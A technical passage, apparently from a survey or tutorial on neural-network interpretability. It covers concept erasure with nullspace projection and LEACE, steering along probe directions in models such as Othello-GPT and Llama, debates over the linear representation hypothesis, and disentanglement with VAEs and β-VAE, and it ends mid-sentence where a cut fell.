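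Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags also caused the errors one would expect when BERT predicted masked words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on words like "the" and "a", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing almost any 738 directions from a hidden state with 768 coordinates would ruin it, and giving the labels back restored only part of the accuracy.

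### Equal class means and the smallest edit

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed how to erase a concept with far less damage. The method builds on a theorem that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. Researchers call this condition linear guardedness.

If every class has the same average hidden state, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss. Replacing each of a probe's scores with the average score for that example's class cannot raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Since the probe is linear, classes with the same average hidden state also have the same average score. After the replacement, every example therefore gets the same score, and the average loss is no higher than the original probe's.

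Conversely, suppose that the averages differ by Δμ. When w = 0 and the constant term is set to predict the share π of positive examples, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is −π(1 − π)Δμ. Moving w a small step along Δμ therefore gives a linear probe with a lower loss than the constant prediction.

Many edits make the averages equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, simply projected out the difference of means. On gender in word vectors, a single projection protected the concept about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and distorted the vectors less. LEACE is the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that makes the averages equal while moving the hidden states by the smallest average squared distance. For two classes, it is

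h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·Δμ] Δμ, with w = Σₕ⁻¹Δμ,

where μ is the average of all hidden states and Σₕ is their covariance. Here w is proportional to the Fisher discriminant, so LEACE reads the concept with the best filter and subtracts it along the difference of means. The general formula, which also covers more than two classes, is

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ), with W = Σₕ^(−1/2).

W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, and P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ. (If Σₕ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take the place of inverses.)

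In the two-coordinate example, LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂). It replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess from the second, which doesn't differ between the classes on average. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also work, but it would move the hidden states by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1.36 for LEACE.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit. On those data, a fitted logistic probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so only held-out data can show whether the erasure worked. Also, a linear score can rank examples better than chance even when its average is the same in both classes. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and −3 in one class and all 0 in the other, both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75.

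Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiments on BERT with the newer methods. These are their results for the 45 part-of-speech tags, where the unedited network predicted 94.1% of words correctly:

| Method | Projections | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
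| Nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept's directions, so the test provided no evidence of use. The same happened for grammatical relations. Mean projection and LEACE did more damage than their random controls for all three properties tested. The original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech therefore holds, but the effect is much smaller than the first experiment suggested.

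### Correlated concepts

Removing a concept can also remove others correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, using classifiers that had no reason to use the erased concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the erased concept was the presence of negation words like "no" and "never". They trained the classifier on examples in which this concept never varied, then applied nullspace projection using data in which the concept was correlated with contradiction. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation words.

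Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is (m, z), where z is the concept and the classifier reads only m. If m and z are correlated in the probe's training data, the probe may learn the weights (0.5, 1). Projecting out this direction changes the first coordinate from m to 0.8m − 0.4z, so the classifier now depends on the concept, which it didn't before. Kumar and colleagues prove that, even if z alone separates the classes perfectly, a probe trained for the widest margin gives weight to m when m also separates the examples closest to the boundary.

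LEACE doesn't train a probe, but the difference of means includes correlated concepts too. Suppose that someone erases gender from a network that tells nurses from surgeons, and that more women than men in the data are nurses. Take any linear readout of the edited states. If gender is unreadable within each profession, the readout has the same average for male and female nurses, say a, and the same average for male and female surgeons, say b. The difference between its averages for women and men is then

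(a − b) · [P(nurse | woman) − P(nurse | man)].

Erasing gender over the whole dataset makes this difference zero, so a must equal b, and the readout no longer separates the professions on average. He and colleagues prove more generally that erasing a concept associated with the task must either remove the linear signal for the task or leave the concept readable among examples with the same task label. They found the second outcome in chest X-rays, where LEACE left the presence of a chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

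To fix this, they made the averages equal within each diagnosis instead, which recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE. Someone testing whether a network uses a concept can likewise fit the edit on data in which the correlated property is constant or balanced. As with the counterexamples for truth probes, this works only for correlations the researcher has thought of.

### Unfamiliar states, nonlinear traces and backup routes

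Erasure may produce hidden states that the network never normally encounters. In the code for size and colour, erasing size sets it to 0 for every object, halfway between large and small, a size no object has. Later layers may then fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to symptoms of disease, which can be absent, and treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts like gender or occupation.

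Smaller edits reduce this problem. In the experiments of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, the cosine similarity between BERT's original and edited states was 0.37 after nullspace projection removed the 45 part-of-speech tags. For LEACE, it was between 0.89 and 0.95 across the three properties. The random control also helps, but removing the same number of directions can move the hidden state a different distance. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the similarity was 0.86 after LEACE removed the 45 tags and 0.97 after random removal, so a fairer control would move the state as far as LEACE does.

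The damage can also be too small, because removal may leave traces of the concept. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied nullspace projection to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. A network's later layers are nonlinear too and might use such traces. Belrose and colleagues suspect that there is no practical way to hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise.

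The network may also rebuild the concept from information elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase the spatial extent of objects. After a single attention step, which moves information between tokens, this property was almost as decodable as it had been before the erasure. The experiment could not determine whether the network had recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

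Concept scrubbing closes some of these routes by applying LEACE at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers receive. They removed parts of speech from seven language models and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte of text. For comparison, SAL is an older method that also makes the class averages equal, but ignores correlations between coordinates:

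| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Predicting each token from its frequency alone would take 2.90 bits for the LLaMA models' test text and 2.66 for Pythia's. The models clearly depend on linear information correlated with parts of speech. But the amount of damage is a poor measure of how much a model depends on the concept, because SAL and LEACE offer the same protection and do very different amounts of damage.

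### Interpreting a positive or a null result

A positive result means that the network needed something in the removed directions, at the edited layers and on the tested inputs. It supports the claim that the network uses the concept itself only if the researcher has accounted for correlated concepts and the random control changed the hidden states about as much. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a property as used only if it can be decoded on validation data and removing it reliably lowers test performance, even after correction for the number of tests, and does so by more than removing a random subspace.

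A positive result also doesn't show what the network uses the information for. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small language model that picked the right name in a forced choice only 31.7% of the time, which is below chance. One possible cause was a direction that encodes whether a name has appeared before. If so, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when the researchers subtracted four times as much. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so the original direction seems to have been improving the model's accuracy.

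Removing parts of a probe's direction can show which parts affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. Removing features that were important to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the output was most sensitive to, so the probe's weights were a poor guide to what the model used.

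Ravichander and colleagues consider a null result more informative than a positive one. If a network still performs its task with a property completely suppressed, it doesn't need the property for that task, whereas a drop in performance can have other causes. Linear erasure at one layer rarely guarantees complete suppression, so a null result after it shows only that the rest of the network doesn't need the linearly readable information at that point. For example, removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, but removing them from layers 5 to 7 did some harm when BERT had to predict hidden words.

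*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a null result for Minerva-7B, a language model that sometimes goes along with a false premise even when its hidden states contain the correct answer. Removing the direction a probe had found for falsehood across a band of layers did not restore the correct answer in any of 25 such cases, while removing the direction of the false answer word restored it in 11. The probe's direction evidently wasn't holding the correct answer back, but the model might still use information about falsehood in some other form.

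Removal can also test whether two effects depend on each other. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found some directions that changed four chat models' self-reported appetite for risk and others that changed their choices in gambling tasks. When the researchers removed either kind, the other kept 92–102% of its effect, so a model's self-reported appetite for risk and its actual choices seem to depend on largely separate directions.

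Gradients can help check whether a network uses a concept without editing its hidden states. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the prediction loss of two Pythia models was to tiny changes along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and with probes for arbitrary labels. For several concepts, this sensitivity peaked early in training and then declined, while the probe's accuracy rose and stayed high. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can't replace removing the concept altogether.

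## Changing the hidden state along a probe's direction

Erasing a concept shows at most that the network's output depended on it. A more specific test is to change the concept's value and check whether the output changes to match. If a probe has found the direction for "large", adding that direction to a small object's hidden state should make the network respond as if the object were large. A probe is less likely to pass this steering test by accident than an erasure test, because almost any edit can damage an output but few edits produce a particular new answer.

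### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

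The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes always had an error of at least 20%, not much better than the 27–29% they got on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached 1.7%, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. To test whether it used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden state by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe predicted a board with one square changed. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board.

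*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. A nonlinear probe can compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so the choice of labels affected nonlinear probes much less.

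With the new labels, a single vector was enough to edit the board. The researchers added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer and looked at the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They counted each illegal move among these, and each legal one missing from them, as an error. These are the average numbers of errors over 1,000 positions:

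| Edit | Flipping a disc | Removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

No single vector could do the same for "black", because turning a white disc black means moving towards "mine" on black's turns and towards "yours" on white's. Steering with a single vector can therefore check whether a researcher's labels fit the network's own format. The nonlinear edit flips discs about as well as the linear one, so its success could not have shown which labels fit. The new labels also suit the task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

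The board only partly explains how the network chooses moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board.

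### Why a good probe can be a poor direction to push

In Othello-GPT, the directions that probes used to read the model's board state also worked for changing it. A probe's direction isn't guaranteed to work for both, because the probe's weights are a filter, and some of them may only cancel noise.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class averages are (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, the two coordinates share most of their noise, and the best probe is w = (1, −0.8). To give an average example without the concept the same score as an average example with it, we have to raise w·h by 2. We can add (2, 0), a step along the difference of means, which lands exactly on the other class's average. We can also add (1.22, −0.98), a step along w. The probe gives both results the same score, but the step along w moves the coordinate that encodes the concept only 61% of the way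 to the other class's average. It also moves the other coordinate, and if that coordinate encodes something else, that changes too.

w may still be the better choice. If the later layers read the concept with the same weights as the probe, a step of length 1.56 along w would produce the full change, instead of a step of length 2. The better direction depends on how the rest of the network reads the hidden state and on what else the push disturbs, so finding it requires an experiment.

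### Comparing directions at equal side effects

A fair experiment has to control the strength of the push, since a direction could look effective only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker measured this disturbance on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each sentence, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token without the push, p₀, and with it, p₁:

K = average over sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁),

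where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. K is zero if the push changes nothing. They then compared directions at strengths that gave the same K.

The directions came from the family (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ described earlier, which approaches the direction of the difference of means as λ grows. Each push moved the hidden state along one of these directions by an amount proportional to the hidden state's length. The effect was measured as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one for truthfulness, and for positive over negative words for sentiment.

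The best probes had λ near τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class, but steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. The best truthfulness probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, and no other direction clearly beat the difference of means. A simple model of steering predicted where it would work best in all six combinations of network and concept. The model assumed that only the push's component along Δμ affects behaviour, as would be true in the two-coordinate example if the later layers used only the first coordinate.

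For sentiment, however, the best probe's direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had 27–56% more effect. Much of this gain disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for fitting and steering, so it may have come partly from correcting for a mismatch between the two sets of texts.

Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of λ that steered best lay at or beyond the range that probed best, toward the difference of means. Because "at or beyond" is a lenient criterion, this is better evidence for the order of the two ranges than for a wide gap between them. Also, interventions that disturb neutral text equally may disturb the task itself by different amounts.

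### Carrying a direction to another model

Directions for reading and steering also transfer differently between models. Two models' hidden states can have different numbers of coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted two linear maps for every pair of models, one each way, using the hidden states for the same neutral texts. If M maps model A's states to model B's, and N maps B's states to A's, then a step v in A becomes Mv in B, while probe weights w become Nᵀw. This is the earlier rule for a change of coordinates, except that N replaces the inverse of M, which may not exist.

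In all 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred difference of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 combinations this share was smaller than the probe's. Directions for reading a concept seem to transfer between models better than directions for changing it.

However, nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive under the criteria set in advance. AUROC also makes the transferred probes look better than they are, because near its maximum it drops only slightly even when much of the separation is lost. The transferred probes kept only 65–79% of their separation as measured by d′, though in nine combinations this was still more than the share of the steering effect that remained. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral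 text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

### Concepts that probes can read but steering barely changes

Several studies from 2026 found concepts that were easy to decode but hard to change. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from an item's hidden state to that of its parent category, and inverted the map to get a direction for each category. They measured accuracy as the share of items for which the correct category's direction gave the highest score. For the causal test, they might subtract the "part of France" direction from the hidden state of "Paris", add the "part of Germany" direction, and count a success if the model then assigned "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

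| Type of item | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, steering | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The directions decoded organisms almost as well in Qwen3 14B as in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but steering succeeded only 12% of the time in Qwen, compared with 65% in Llama. Steering in Llama also became much less effective when the directions were fitted on one type of item and tested on another, although accuracy stayed fairly high.

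Where steering worked, its effects were quite specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, pushes along the fitted directions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random pushes of the same size. One edit changed only the country of the city of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco. The model then also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia.

These results are also some evidence against steering with class averages. In the same model, using the average hidden state of each category's members as its direction gave a steering success of 0.16, compared with 0.35 for a trained linear classifier and 0.56 for the inverted map. But this measure doesn't include side effects, so the result doesn't directly contradict Sadeghi and Becker.

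*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined when in training a probe's direction begins to affect the output. The study covered six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight checkpoints, on tasks that contrast simple answer formats. From the first checkpoint, after 1,000 of 143,000 steps, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model. Yet in 43 of the 48 model-checkpoint pairs, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes of the same length. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the push made the correct answer less likely. About two of the 48 pairs would cross the threshold for a larger effect by chance.

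The largest model's accuracy was close to chance at the first checkpoint, so the early probes detected information that the model could not yet use. They may have picked up differences in the wording of the prompts, which even an untrained network preserves. Xun also moved the hidden state only along a logistic probe's weights, one layer at a time. Such weights can be a poor choice for steering, so the difference of means might still have worked.

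Steering is probably a poor tool for correcting mistakes, even when a probe can detect them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly in at least 60% of attempts but sometimes gets wrong. A probe distinguished these occasional errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of steering reliably improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions, although steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the conditions that Liu examined in full. Steering along a direction shared by all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

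It isn't surprising that steering failed with a signal that weak, but a stronger probe, which separated the occasional errors from correct answers with about 81% accuracy, didn't provide a useful steering direction either. Steering along its direction gained 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. A small trained network that made a different edit for each hidden state gained 2.8 points. Perhaps a fixed vector can't do much here because each question needs a different correction.

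Sadeghi and Becker found a similar result with factual questions. Steering towards "unknown" made their models answer "I don't know" more often, by 18–44 percentage points on wrong answers that varied between attempts and by 2–5 points on wrong answers that the models gave consistently. Steering rarely corrected wrong answers. Among questions that a model answered wrongly but got right in another attempt, it corrected 3–11%, compared with 6–9% for a random push with the same side effect.

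### Steering towards an answer that the logit lens cannot read

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected to find more cases of this kind but mostly found the reverse. The study used function vectors, which capture a task such as naming a country's capital. Researchers compute a function vector by averaging the hidden states of prompts that contain worked examples of the task and subtracting the average for prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the hidden state of a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. Nadaf compared the effect of adding these vectors with the results of the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which tokens score highest.

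On the capitals task, steering Llama-3.1-8B produced the correct answer 88.0% of the time. Without steering, the logit lens ranked the correct answer among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering worked but the lens did not reveal the answer in 10 of the 72 task-model pairs. In three pairs, the lens revealed the answer but steering did not work.

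The logit lens is weak at reading hidden states because it has no trained weights. In five of the ten cases, a nonlinear probe could recover the answer. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the nonlinear probe's top ten guesses included the right answer 91% of the time in one Gemma model, compared with 8% for the lens. Control tasks were essential for interpreting such scores. On object colours, the nonlinear probe's top ten included the right answer more than 80% of the time, but so did the top ten of a probe trained on shuffled answers, because only a few colours are common.

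In the other five cases, steering worked although no decoder could read the answer. The best layers for adding function vectors came early in the network, and later layers then computed the answer. Nadaf concludes that the vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", and not the answer. The theorem behind LEACE implies that the instruction is linearly decodable to some extent, since a function vector is a difference between two class averages. The logit lens tested for the answer, which is a different concept, so these cases don't show that a vector can steer a concept that is absent from the hidden states.

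### Arguments for linear representations

The linear representation hypothesis would explain why probes and steering work as often as they do. Park and colleagues formalised it in 2023. According to Nadaf, they distinguish the vectors used to read a concept from those used to add it, and connect the two through a "causal inner product", a rule for measuring lengths and angles under which each reading vector corresponds to one adding vector. In this form, the hypothesis allows the best steering direction to differ from the direction of a probe's weights in ordinary coordinates, so the results of Sadeghi and Becker are compatible with it.

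*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a transformer's design makes linear representations necessary. The layer that produces the output is linear, and so is the step by which attention copies information from one token to another. Suppose such a linear step extracts the feature "France" from the hidden state h as w·h in every context, whether the text mentions the country or only Paris. The weights w are fixed after training, so the extracted information must lie along the same direction every time.

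The theorem is correct but narrower than it seems, because its definition of a feature requires that a linear step can read it. A transformer's feed-forward layers apply nonlinear functions and could use information that no linear readout can recover. So the theorem shows what form a feature must take if a linear step reads it, but not that every feature the network uses takes that form.

In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe worked too. The nonlinear output layer let the network solve the task whether or not a linear probe could read its hidden states.

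The hypothesis predicts more than linear readability, as the circular representation of the days of the week shows. If the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle, a linear readout can pick out any one of them, because a straight line can separate each point from the other six. But no fixed vector means "one day later", since the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday moves it slightly towards Wednesday. A rotation would work for every day. Engels and colleagues found such circles in language models. These circles fit the hypothesis only if features can have more than one dimension.

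### One vector with four effects

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) argues against the hypothesis's two core ideas, scaling and addition. One experiment used gradient descent to find a single vector v that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one of them writing with negative sentiment. Only the length of v determined the task, and each of four multiples of v produced one task and not the others. If length controlled intensity, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour.

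In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

A network's nonlinear layers make such effects possible. Let x be the length of the push along v, and write r(z) for the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Then

r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2)

equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2 and every greater length. Three neurons are therefore enough to respond to a push of one length and ignore pushes of twice that length or more. Other neurons could respond to the longer ones.

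One objection is that gradient descent may have found vectors that no text would produce, whereas the hypothesis is about how a network represents concepts when it processes text. A network could represent its own features linearly and still behave unusually on vectors designed to disrupt it.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call the usual steering vectors more natural, since an average of many hidden states is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt accepts that a good definition of "natural" may exist, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to provide a precise one. One possible definition requires the edited hidden state to resemble those that real text produces. But Liu cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering in general takes hidden states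 outside the set that prompts can reach, so a strict version of this test might rule out ordinary steering vectors too.

The objection does limit what we can conclude from the experiments. Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear, and experiments on specially trained vectors can't show how common these are. However common they are, a vector tested at one strength may do something different at another, and two vectors that are safe separately may not be safe together, so researchers need to test the strengths and combinations they plan to use.

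Other evidence against a strictly linear picture doesn't depend on specially designed vectors. Hewitt mentions work by Csordás and colleagues in which small recurrent networks learned an onion-like, nonlinear code for positions in a sequence through ordinary training. The same steering vector can also work on one input and fail on the next. To explain this, Gao (2026) proposes in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that each concept has a central axis surrounded by regions that are more or less sensitive to steering.

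Successful steering doesn't identify the direction the network itself uses for a concept. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts and recovered the matching features at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Either the vectors did not encode the concepts they steered, or the autoencoder's features described them poorly.

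## Training a network so that each axis carries one factor

Probing, erasure and steering look for directions in an already trained network. Disentanglement methods change the training so that the axes themselves become meaningful. Some use no labels and rely on a penalty that favours independent axes, while others use labelled concepts to decide what each axis should stand for.

### The variational autoencoder

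Most of the label-free methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent code z, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from z. Each coordinate of z, called a latent variable, is an axis that should carry one factor.

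In a VAE, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent variable, and the code is a random draw:

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ,

where εⱼ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. Since μⱼ and σⱼ enter through ordinary arithmetic, gradient descent can still train the encoder. Training maximises the average over all images of

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original image. The KL penalty measures how far q(z|x), the distribution of codes for this image, is from the prior p(z), in which every latent variable is independent standard normal noise. For one latent variable it equals

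½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

This is zero only if μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1. A latent variable with these values for every image is pure noise and carries no information. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats to the penalty (a nat is 1.44 bits). The penalty therefore increases the loss when latent variables carry information.

### Raising the price: β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a constant β:

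E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. With a larger β, the code keeps only the information that improves the reconstruction most. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) measured what is kept in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, using a simplified model that received the true factors of simple drawings through noisy channels. With a capacity of 3.1 nats, the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because placing a shape a few pixels off causes a large pixel-by-pixel error.

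A high β therefore blurs reconstructions and makes the code lose factors that change few pixels. To recover the detail, Burgess and colleagues replaced the penalty with γ|KL − C| and gradually raised the target C during training, so that the code could carry more information.

### Test images and latent traversals

Checking whether an axis carries one factor is easiest when the factors are known, so researchers mostly use images generated from a list of settings:

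| Dataset | Images | Factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 white shapes on black | shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 colour scenes with one object | shape (4), size (8), orientation (15), colours of floor, wall and object (10 each) |
| MPI3D | simulated and real versions | object's colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, horizontal axis, vertical axis |

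In dSprites and Shapes3D, every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so the factors are independent. This suits methods that look for independent axes, but factors in ordinary photographs are often correlated.

Researchers usually inspect a trained model with a latent traversal. They encode an image, move one latent variable from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decode the result at each step. If the axis carries one factor, only one property of the image changes. A traversal is the same kind of experiment as steering, but it moves along an axis instead of a fitted direction.

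On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues found that a β-VAE with β = 4 used one latent variable for each position coordinate, one for size and two for rotation, which behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle. In the ordinary VAE, almost every latent variable mixed at least two factors. On photographs of faces, a β-VAE separated the direction of the head from emotion and hair style, while the VAE mixed it with emotion and gender. On a disentanglement metric that the researchers devised, the β-VAE scored 99.2% on dSprites and the VAE scored 61.6%. However, *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) showed that a model that ignored rotation could still score 100% on this metric.

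Each traversal shows only what happens to one starting image in one trained model. Kim and Mnih point out that a fair comparison of methods would require someone to inspect a great many traversals, but they had no alternative for data with unknown factors.

### Why latent variables collapse

Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement first improves and then worsens as β rises. Vu, Wan and Wei saw the same pattern on dSprites, Shapes3D and the real version of MPI3D, with β from 1 to 256 (*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, 2026). They argue that a high β removes the information that disentanglement scores need to be meaningful.

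A case with one factor and one latent variable shows how this happens. Suppose that the data x is a single number with variance v, that encoder and decoder are linear, and that the decoder assumes its errors have variance s². Solving for the best encoder and decoder shows that the latent variable carries

½ ln(v / βs²) nats

if v is greater than βs², and nothing otherwise. Now take s² = 1 and two factors that affect different pixels, one with variance 10 and one with variance 2. A model with β = 1 keeps both, one with β = 4 keeps only the larger, and one with β = 12 keeps neither.

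Collapse is even more likely if the decoder also learns s². In the same example, the average squared error of the best reconstruction is βs², so a decoder that matches its assumed variance to its actual errors raises s² to βs². This makes the latent variable less worthwhile, the errors grow by another factor of β, and the process repeats until the latent variable carries no information. Vu and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models with normally distributed data and learned decoder noise, any β above 1 leads to a code with no information about the factors.

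The decline was more gradual in their deep networks, which had no learned noise level. The theorem doesn't cover such networks, so it explains a mechanism but doesn't predict where a real β-VAE will fail.

Vu and colleagues' remedy is to add λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss, so that reconstruction keeps a minimum weight however large the learned noise becomes. In linear simulations, the code stayed informative even at β = 32. In deep networks already trained for 150,000 steps at a high β, another 50,000 steps with the extra term improved both image reconstruction and disentanglement scores. They acknowledge that an informative code can still have the wrong axes.

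### Three penalties in one

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that β raises three different penalties at once. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of one latent variable. For any image and code,

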